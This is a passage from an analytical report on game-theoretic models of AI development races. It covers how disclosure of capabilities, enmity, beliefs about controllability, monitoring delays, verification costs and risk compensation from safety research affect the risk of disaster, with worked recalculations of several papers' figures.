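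With two teams, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once μ, the importance of capability, exceeds about 2.5 when enmity (e) is 0.2, about 1.7 when e is 0.5, and about 1.44 when e is 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement.

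Distrust of a rival's control can also change which policy is safer, because it raises effective enmity. The steps above also hold with e′ in place of e. If two teams with e = 0.2 and μ = 2 trust each other's control as much as their own, the winner skips on average 12 per cent of precautions with private information and 10 per cent with public, so openness is slightly safer. If each thinks the other is only half as able to keep control, e′ is 0.6 and the figures become 21 and 27 per cent. Openness is then the riskier policy, even if the teams' actual systems are no different.

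Private information also creates an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. At μ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent, because it is very unlikely that all five teams are weak. Armstrong and colleagues don't think this is much of a reason to split teams up, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other for the risk to fall.

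### Adding luck to the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They have two states in mind, racing to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. Capabilities, safety levels and payoffs are as before, but a state with score k₁ now beats a state with score k₂ with probability

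exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Economists call this a *contest success function*. The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the winner is chosen by a coin toss. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 73 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20, and as m grows without limit the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues. (Roussel and colleagues use the same function, with 1/σ in place of m.)

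Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three settings. They think complete ignorance is a lower limit rather than a realistic case, since states usually have some idea of how to build what they want. Private information is closer to most military races. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. Public information describes states that display their capabilities, as both superpowers did with hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953, or that can't keep spies out.

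For each setting they look for an equilibrium and then average the risk over all the capabilities the two states might have. With no information, the safety level is

s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), with a ceiling of 1,

where F(c) is the probability that a state's capability plus its luck comes to less than c. Luck makes the bracket smaller and so makes states safer. Without luck the bracket equals 1 and the formula becomes the familiar μ/(2e). They also give a formula for private information. With public information they prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, but no formula describes it, so they find it by computer.

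One public case is simple enough to work out by hand, and this report has done so. When the two states are equally capable, each wins half the time, and a cut of ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4. The gain is εsem/4 and the cost is ε/2, so

s = 2/(me), again with a ceiling of 1.

At e = 0.9, two equal states take 56 per cent of precautions when m is 4, 32 per cent when it is 7, and 11 per cent when it is 20. Luck thus softens the original model's most alarming result, that equal teams take no precautions.

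### Two opposite effects of disclosure

When the states in this model learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart. The weaker one then has little hope of catching up, so both can be careful. Or they may discover that they are close, and cut their precautions drastically to get ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information "except under high decisiveness". They add in the body of the paper that the exception also requires high enmity. In their main example, where μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is riskier when m is below 6, and public information is riskier when m is above 6.

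They explain that as luck becomes more important, the weaker state wins more often, which by itself adds danger because weaker states are less careful. But cutting precautions also does less to improve a state's chances of winning, so states cut less. With public information, two closely matched states cut precautions for a very small advantage when luck matters little. A little more luck makes that advantage unreliable, so they quickly become safer. With private information, a state doesn't know whether the race is close, so it responds more slowly.

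Whether a tiny lead guarantees victory therefore explains the difference between the two papers. In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager call the assumption that it does one of two extreme assumptions behind the result of Armstrong and colleagues. The other is that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Relaxing this makes the race more dangerous in all three settings. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and e is 0.9, the no-information safety level falls by 45 per cent wherever the ceiling of 1 doesn't apply, because a state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. In the build-or-hold game, a second dangerous system gave players a reason to stand aside, but here they can't, so it only makes them more careless.

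### A problem with the private-information figures

The draft gives average safety levels at two values of m, and the table below shows them as risks. The remaining figures were calculated for this report, with the same μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, recalculated | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
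| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The two private columns differ because the published formula seems to contain a mistake. It calculates a state's chance of winning from luck and the gap in *capability* between the two states. But luck acts on the gap in *scores*, which is smaller because stronger states take more precautions. The formula therefore understates how much luck matters and overstates how reckless states would be.

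The published strategies are not an equilibrium, because a state can sometimes do better by departing from the formula when its rival follows it. At m = 7, the most capable state possible takes 83 per cent of precautions under the formula, but it would do better with about 90 per cent against such a rival.

Solving the private case again numerically for this report, using the gap in scores, gave risks of roughly 23 and 38 per cent. Both are below the risks with public information, which a separate calculation confirmed. In this example, private information is therefore safer at both levels of decisiveness, even when luck is added.

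This check covers a single pair of values for μ and e, and openness may still be safer elsewhere. It certainly is in the original model when both are low. The two effects of disclosure are real as well. What the example can't support is the claim that public information is *usually* the safer of the two. The pair of values is also an unusual one, because without luck the two settings are almost exactly tied there. (The paper prints a condition for when public information is riskier in a race without luck, but with a cube where the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a square.)

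### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of private information with a large gap. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Believing that it was behind, the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by proving how many missiles it had.

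Sputnik is their example of a race in which capabilities were public and the gap between rivals was small. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme, but he reversed that decision after the launch in October 1957, and an American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and assembled its first weapon in 1979 without setting off a race with its rivals. In the last case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to compete.

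These cases show that beliefs about a rival's capability can start or prevent a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because most of them concern how fast states armed themselves rather than which precautions they dropped. The missile race also doesn't fit the private setting very well. In the model, a state is unsure of its rival's capability but right about the odds, whereas the US Air Force was badly wrong. Albert Einstein described a similar mistake in 1947, when he said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Neither paper allows for errors of this kind, which better information would correct.

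The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that decisiveness changes during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments understood much better what the work required, and spending rose steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early in a race and secrecy near the end. Tan similarly finds that verification slows an AGI race during development but makes its final stage less stable. If the recalculated figures are right, the case for secrecy late in a race is stronger than the case for openness early on.

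The draft links decisiveness in AI to how progress happens. If developers can reach advanced AI by training known kinds of systems with more computing power, the team with the most computing power is likely to win, and Emery and colleagues think that teams should then hide how well they are doing. If advanced AI still depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, luck matters more and a laggard has a better chance of winning.

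### Precautions and beliefs that stay hidden

In both papers, teams can be uncertain only about capability. They never inspect each other's precautions. Each team predicts its rival's choice by assuming the rival is rational, and because all the teams choose at once, none can respond to what another does. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions about what rivals can observe don't arise in a race like this.

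A different model, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), shows why information about precautions might have the opposite effect from information about capability. In this model, a team that ignores safety is found out with some probability, and then earns nothing because nobody will adopt its product. The more likely exposure is, the less a team gains by cutting corners. But this penalty depends on customers, so it would do little to restrain a military project with no product to sell.

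Neither paper lets a team learn what its rival believes about control, or how good the rival's control really is. The example of the two distrustful teams, with e = 0.2 and μ = 2, gives some idea of how much such knowledge could reduce risk. When their capabilities are public, the winner skips 27 per cent of precautions on average. Making capabilities private would lower that to 21 per cent. Convincing each team that its rival is as able to keep control as it is would lower it to 10 per cent, even while capabilities stay public.

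## Whether rivals who can watch each other slow down

In most of the races described so far, every team chooses only once, so there is no time to convince a rival of anything. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model. In a longer race, a team that slows down can see whether its rival slows down too, and speed up again if it doesn't.

An early model of this kind, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), lets two players decide in each period whether to build a technology or wait until they understand it better. The fullest treatment is in two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. In *Racing to Ruin* (July), a firm that stops can never restart, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September), firms can change speed at any time.

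In both papers, beliefs about control affect the model through the *hazard*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The papers assume that the firms know the hazard. But firms act on what they believe, so the hazard can also represent a shared belief. The less controllable the firms think the technology is, the higher the hazard they expect.

### Two limits on how far a race goes

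In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology level and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's level and lasts until both firms stop, after which their profits are safe.

A little more development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but also puts all of them at risk. If its rival isn't advancing, the firm should therefore stop once the hazard reaches the growth rate of its profits. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find two limits on how far the technology advances.

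The lower limit is the point at which a monopolist (a firm whose rival never started) would stop. Competing firms always go at least this far, because in the model a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from further progress.

The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it always thought its rival was about to stop advancing. Such a firm overestimates the profits from continuing, since it expects to pull ahead of a rival that is in fact keeping up. Firms do not advance the technology past this point in any equilibrium.

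1. Suppose both firms have reached the upper limit and one of them stops. The other now really does face a frozen rival, so the optimistic calculation is correct for it, and it stops too.
2. Each firm can work this out in advance. It knows that by stopping at the limit it will bring its rival to a stop as well.
3. Going past the limit would be a mistake even against a frozen rival. It is a worse mistake against a moving one, which erodes the firm's profits and prolongs the danger. Both firms therefore stop.

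The two firms either stop together at the upper limit, or stop at different times with the leader still below it. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, as long as each sees immediately when another stops.

Racing until the upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. By this report's calculation, the parameters from their figures give a lower limit of 1.9 units of time, with a 44 per cent chance of disaster along the way, and an upper limit of 3.5, with a 78 per cent chance. If the firms could sign a binding agreement, they would stop after 1.0 units, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Watching each other guarantees that the race ends, but it may end much later than either firm would like.

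Shared pessimism lowers both limits. If the firms in this example believed the hazard to be twice its true level, the upper limit would fall from 3.5 to 1.7 and the actual chance of disaster from 78 to 39 per cent. If they believed it to be half its true level, the upper limit would rise to 5.2 and the chance of disaster to 97 per cent. A shared belief about control matters here because a firm that stops keeps profits that are no longer in danger. It cancelled out in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where every team had to build.

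That depends on stopping really ending the danger. If the technology stays dangerous after development stops, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm should stop only when the growth rate of its profits is no higher than

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast further development raises it, and r is the discount rate. Suppose profits grow by 8 per cent per unit of time, λ′ is 0.01 and r is 0.05. With a hazard of 5 per cent the formula gives 10 per cent, so the firms stop. With a hazard of 15 per cent it gives 5 per cent, and they continue. Firms that already live with a severe risk have little future left to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. Pessimism about the next step in development therefore shortens a race, but pessimism about systems that already exist can prolong it.

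### When news of a stop travels slowly

Firms may not notice immediately that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay, so a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing. The firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival is creating. If the average delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

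In their numerical example, the hazard is 1, so a continuing race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Measured against current profits, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.18. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if rivals take more than 15 units on average to notice a stop. With a 15-unit average delay, by this report's calculation, a rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing a stop before disaster. Even such poor monitoring is enough to prevent endless racing because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much.

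With faster detection, each firm is also tempted to let the other stop first. The firm that stops second gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped, so each may wait for the other to give in, which economists call a war of attrition. This standoff can't last long if detection is fast, because the lead is small and every moment of waiting harms both firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

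### A rival that may never stop

These results assume that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. A rational firm that was certain of controlling its own system would also never stop, because it would see no hazard in continuing. A firm that counts on its rival being rational may therefore also be counting on the rival to share its fear of losing control.

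Rational firms can stop early in two ways. Both can stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm that thinks its rival is about 8 per cent likely to be rational. The values are this report's calculations from the formulas and parameters in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

| Average delay in detection | Stop at the agreed time | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first | Race forever |
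|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

In the two middle-left columns, the assumption is that a rational rival stops at the agreed time, and in the last two, that it races until it sees a stop.

With a delay of 3.3, an agreed stop can hold, because a firm that kept racing until it could check on its rival would run too much risk in the meantime. Endless racing is also an equilibrium, because neither firm wants to stop first.

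With a delay of 1.0, each firm can check on the other quickly enough that it would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither would keep an agreement to stop. Stopping first is still too risky, so racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. With a delay of 0.4, a rational rival would respond so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever. One firm can then stop and the other can follow.

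Fudenberg and Koh find that at this level of trust the agreed stop fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3, and that early stopping becomes possible again below about 0.56. Improving detection from poor to moderate can therefore do harm. By this report's calculation, this happens in the example only if a firm thinks its rival is between about 7 and 12 per cent likely to be rational.

More generally, the outcome depends on which of three zones the firms' trust falls in:

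- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
- With high trust, stopping first can pay, and there is a ceiling on the probability that two rational firms race forever.

That ceiling falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. For the firm in the table, the ceiling is 75 per cent when the delay is 0.4, and 30 per cent even if detection is instant. If the firms instead thought each other as likely to be rational as not, instant detection would lower the ceiling to about 0.2 per cent, so better monitoring can't make up for a belief that the rival will never stop.

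### When firms can change speed

A firm that pauses can usually start again, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed.

There is no hazard while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and may grow with how far the firm is past the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

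The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both firms always develop at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further but then waits if it gains by waiting. When the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race instead of waiting.

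Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If two equally capable firms start at the threshold, the value of each pattern per unit of current profit is easy to find.

1. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard. With a discount rate of r, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
2. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard λ acts like an addition to the discount rate. Racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).
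3. Pacing is at least as good as racing when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

In a real race the hazard would probably rise as the firms moved further from the threshold. The paper therefore uses the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the effective hazard must be at least 0.02, or 2 per cent a year if time is measured in years.

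This is also the first of the paper's two equilibrium cutoffs, and the second is (1 − g)α. A firm that slows from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm gets (1 − g)β of this back, because the rival erodes its profits more slowly. If the rival keeps racing, the firm gets nothing back, so the hazard has to be higher before a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

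The next table adds values chosen for this report, α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and r = 0.10, which put the cutoffs at 0.02 and 0.05.

| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 2.5% | 11.8 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 3.5% | 10.5 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Only pacing |

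If the firms respond only to current capabilities and safety, they can only race when they have little pessimism about control. At moderate pessimism, either racing or pacing can last, and at greater pessimism, racing breaks down. If the firms can also make threats based on past behaviour, pacing can still last at moderate pessimism, because each can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up.

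This table no longer contains a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is below 2 per cent, both firms prefer the race, the case called Deadlock in the build-or-hold game. Once both prefer pacing, it can last, because each can see a breach and respond. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may both prefer a race that the public would not accept.

Pessimism also makes firms willing to wait longer for safety to catch up. By this report's calculation, two equally capable firms that are ahead of the threshold would pause for up to 3.6 years at a constant hazard of 3.5 per cent, and up to 6.9 years at 6 per cent. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would race despite the danger. An agreement to pace therefore has to come before the technology gets too far ahead of safety.

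### Progress that rivals cannot see

Rivals usually see a company's released products but not the systems it is still testing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it. A firm can race unnoticed for the length of the lag and build a lead that its rival can never close, even if the rival then starts racing too.

The prisoner's dilemma returns here, because firms that both prefer pacing may be unable to sustain it. By this report's calculation, using the numbers above, they can sustain it with a lag of at most five months at a hazard of 2.1 per cent, 2.2 years at 2.5 per cent, and 8 years at 3.5 per cent. At hazards of 5 per cent or more, they can sustain it with any lag. Firms that fear the technology more can tolerate more secrecy, because the lead they could gain by cheating is less attractive to them. But joint racing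 is also an equilibrium at every lag, under the weaker definition of equilibrium that the paper uses here.

These figures probably understate the problem, since the model assumes that a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. The lag also occurs in practice. In 2026 the evaluation group METR studied how quickly Anthropic's AI was improving. According to thezvi's commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, unreleased models showed an acceleration that was not clear from the public ones. The paper suggests that evaluators embedded in a company could shorten or remove the lag by reporting its internal progress.

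Governments that agree to pause face a similar problem, and they also have to pay for inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so the leader has that long to find out and restart. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, which cuts the time available to 8.6 months one year into the pause and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors then have to work harder to catch a cheat in time.

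At the start, a 32 per cent chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it. Once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, the inspections needed would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

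The result also depends heavily on how much the two countries believe advancing raises the risk of catastrophe. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. With these figures, the countries need 6.9 months to respond. If they instead believed the last two figures were 15 and 30 per cent, they would need 13.1 months by this report's calculation, which is more than they have even on the first day. If they believed the figures were 30 and 50 per cent, 1.6 months would be enough. With Gan's probabilities, halving the cost of inspections would lower the time needed to 3.4 months, and doubling the cost would raise it to 13.8. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that a moderate change in belief can matter about as much as a large change in the cost of inspections.

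### When the rivals disagree about the danger

If the two firms held different beliefs about the hazard, some of Fudenberg and Koh's results would probably fail. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* holds because a firm that sees its rival stop there wants to stop too, but a more confident firm would carry on. In the market-share example, suppose one firm knows the true hazard and the other believes it is half as high. If the first firm stops at 3.5, the second continues to 4.4, and the actual chance of disaster rises from 78 to 91 per cent (this report's calculation). The first firm has less reason to stop at 3.5 if it expects this.

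Threats fail in a similar way when firms can change speed. Suppose one firm estimates the effective hazard at 3.5 per cent a year and the other at 1 per cent. The first wants to pace, and threatens to race if the second speeds up. But the second prefers a race to pacing, so the threat does not deter it. With the numbers in the table, pacing lasts only if both firms estimate the hazard at 2 per cent or more.

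Slowing down may be harder still if each firm trusts its own control of AI more than its rival's, because each then thinks the hazard is lower when it is ahead. Under the pacing profile, a leader waits while its rival catches up, but a leader with this belief would see waiting as giving up the safer arrangement. It might agree to a slower race only if it could keep its lead.

Watching a rival could reduce such disagreements. A firm that gives up profits by pausing provides better evidence that it fears the technology than a firm that only says so. But a firm that keeps racing may be confident of its own control or may distrust everyone else's, and rivals can't tell which from its speed alone. Both papers leave out this way of learning about the hazard because the firms in their models already know it.

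### Seeing what rivals can do and what they are doing

In the one-shot race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery and colleagues, disclosing capabilities can raise the risk. A team in these models can use the information to decide how much safety to give up, but not to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach.

When rivals can observe each other's *conduct* in a race that unfolds over time, a firm can stop because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. It can also keep to a slow pace because it knows that its rival would notice if it sped up.

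The two kinds of information overlap in practice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms observe each other's capability and infer from its changes how fast the other is moving. A single disclosure mainly reveals how close the race is. Regular disclosures also reveal whether a rival is keeping its word, but they still show a laggard how far behind it is. None of the models covered here lets firms both cut precautions and respond to each other over time, so it remains unclear which kind of information would have the stronger effect.

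Developers can at least report how fast they are moving without explaining how they do it. Anthropic did something like this with the METR study, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted the details of what was driving the speedup, partly because they might give others what its co-founder Sam McCandlish called "a roadmap" for going faster. The redactions made METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

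An evaluator helps rivals sustain a slower pace only if it reports how fast they are developing AI. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but their first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A favourable report might persuade a rival that OpenAI can control its systems, but it would not show whether OpenAI had slowed down.

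## How safety research and warnings change the race

When rivals learn that AI has become easier to control, they may go faster. This is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, and it can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety research. Warnings that AI is hard to control can backfire too, because the people who give them usually also say how powerful AI is.

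### Safety gains that teams spend on speed

Risk compensation can cancel a safety gain completely, as this report shows by extending the no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues. In the extended model, the chance of control is s − d, where *d* is a risk that no precaution removes.

1. Winning in place of a rival is now worth (s − d)e, so a cut of ε in safety gains a team ε(s − d)e/μ.
2. The cut still costs ε/n.
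3. Setting the two equal gives s = d + μ/(en), with a ceiling of 1.

Unless the teams already take every precaution, the winner's chance of control is therefore μ/(en), regardless of d. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 0.8, the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If researchers remove the extra risk by lowering d from 0.2 to 0, winning becomes more valuable, so the teams compete harder and cut their precautions from 60 to 40 per cent, which leaves the risk of disaster unchanged. Lowering d reduces the total risk only while d is above 0.6, where both teams already take every precaution.

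The teams act on their beliefs about d, which may be wrong. If researchers remove the risk and the teams don't notice, the teams keep 60 per cent of their precautions and the risk of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If the teams believe in a breakthrough that doesn't work, they cut their precautions to 40 per cent and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

Other kinds of safety research have different effects in the same two-team race. These figures are also this report's own.

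| What the research does | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a fixed risk (d falls from 0.2 to 0) | 0.6 to 0.4 | 60% to 60% |
| Makes full precautions more reliable (q rises from 0.8 to 1) | 0.4 to 0.4 | 68% to 60% |
| Gives a careless builder a 20% chance of control instead of none | 0.4 to 0.15 | 60% to 68% |
| Halves the speed that each precaution costs | 0.4 to 0.8 | 60% to 20% |

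Making precautions slow teams down less helps most here, because a team that drops one then gains only half as much speed as before. Research that protects careless builders does harm, because it gives teams less reason to be careful.

Good news can also lead players who were holding back to build. In the build-or-hold game with v = 0.5 and e = 0.8, research that raises q from 0.4 to 0.7 turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Players who had kept an agreement to hold now build, and each gets 0.42 instead of 0.50.

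### The temptation of a partly safe technology

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find the same pattern in a race that unfolds over time. In their model, mentioned earlier, two states choose between using a risky technology and waiting.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. It can use the most powerful version of the technology its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better and can use more safely. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it wins without risk of disaster. The payoffs match those of the earlier models.

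The next table shows the chance that a race ends in disaster if it starts with a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. The figures are this report's own calculations from the model, using the parameters of the paper's main example. Each use of the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk. Where the model has several equilibria, the table gives the safest, as Stafford and colleagues do.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Overall risk, e = 0.3 | Overall risk, e = 0.6 |
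|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. When that risk is below about 17 per cent, both use their most powerful version immediately. Research that lowers that version's risk from 25 to 15 per cent therefore raises the overall risk from 4 to 16 per cent. Even lowering the version's risk to 6 per cent leaves the race slightly more dangerous than before.

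When enmity is 0.6, the same improvement from 25 to 15 per cent lowers the overall risk from 27 to 16 per cent, because the states were already using their most powerful versions. Safety research is thus more likely to help when the rivals are more hostile, although Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never makes the race safer. Risk compensation can also offset most of a safety gain without reversing it. At the same level of enmity, lowering the risk of the most powerful version from 35 to 6 per cent reduces the overall risk only from 8 to 6 per cent.

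### When a laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues find that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. This happens when the trailing state badly wants to avoid losing and its technology is good enough to give it a chance.

Another of their examples shows why. Each time the laggard uses its best technology, it has a 9 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The leader can use an equally powerful but better understood version, with up to a 19 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster. (This report chose the chances of winning from the range in the paper's chart.)

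By this report's calculation, if new discoveries are rare, the laggard gambles when it expects less harm from its own attempt than from the leader's. As a share of the harm from a disaster, the laggard's expected harm is 0.11 from its own attempt and 0.01 + 0.19e from the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0.8, the expected harm from the leader's attempt is 0.16, so the laggard gambles, and the race has a 29 per cent chance of ending in disaster. That chance falls to 5 per cent if the laggard catches up first, because both states can then use the better understood version. At e = 0.4, the expected harm from the leader's attempt is 0.09, so the laggard waits, and the risk of disaster is about 5 per cent whether or not it catches up.

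Other countries should not necessarily help every laggard. A laggard too weak to have a real chance of winning does better to wait, and partial help could make it reckless. Stafford and colleagues think outsiders may do more good by reducing enmity or by discouraging both sides from using the technology.

### When safety work still helps

Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research reliably reduces risk once rivals already use their most powerful technology at every stage of the race. Before that point, small safety improvements may only persuade rivals to start using it. In 2022, they wrote that major military powers had held back fully autonomous weapons for fear of fatal mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might convince governments that the weapons were safe enough to deploy. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until these make a large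 difference.

They also suggest making the weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the stronger one. In the example with e = 0.3, suppose the most powerful version carries an 18 per cent risk. By this report's calculation, lowering the weaker version's risk from 5 to 2 per cent leads states that draw level to switch to it, and the overall risk falls from about 9 to 3 per cent.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the effect of safety research depends on what it improves. Research that makes the safety threshold rise faster favours pacing, because firms then give up less speed by staying within it. With the profit figures used earlier and a constant hazard of 2.5 per cent a year, both racing and pacing are equilibria when the threshold rises at half of full speed. When it rises at 80 per cent of full speed, pacing is the only equilibrium, by this report's calculation.

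By contrast, research that makes it less dangerous to *exceed* the threshold encourages racing. If it lowers the hazard from 6 to 1 per cent a year, firms that would have stayed at the threshold race past it. Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold. When safety improves quickly, that distance grows slowly for firms that race, so racing is less dangerous too.

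Safety research has its full effect if developers can't respond by speeding up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single laboratory whose regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research. The laboratory still reaches each level of capability on the same date. If the regulator accepts a loss to customers equal to about two months of service, and does more of the safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. However, safety research can itself advance capability.

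A policy that does not limit how fast laboratories develop AI gives less assurance of safety. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

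Some philosophers worry about safety measures even where there is no rival. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) compares AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands would let her climb higher, so her fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones. If AI is certain to fail eventually and safety measures only let it become more powerful first, those measures make the failure worse. The conclusion depends heavily on that certainty, because if the chalk gave her a good chance of reaching the top, withholding it could be worse.

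### Trading discoveries for restraint

Sharing knowledge with a rival is less likely to backfire if the rival agrees to stop racing in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models such a pact. Stafford and Trager name the pact after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

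In their model, two states do AI research that brings steady benefits but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. The first to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, gains a lasting advantage. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

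The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets technology without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because the leader shares only what it has already tested.

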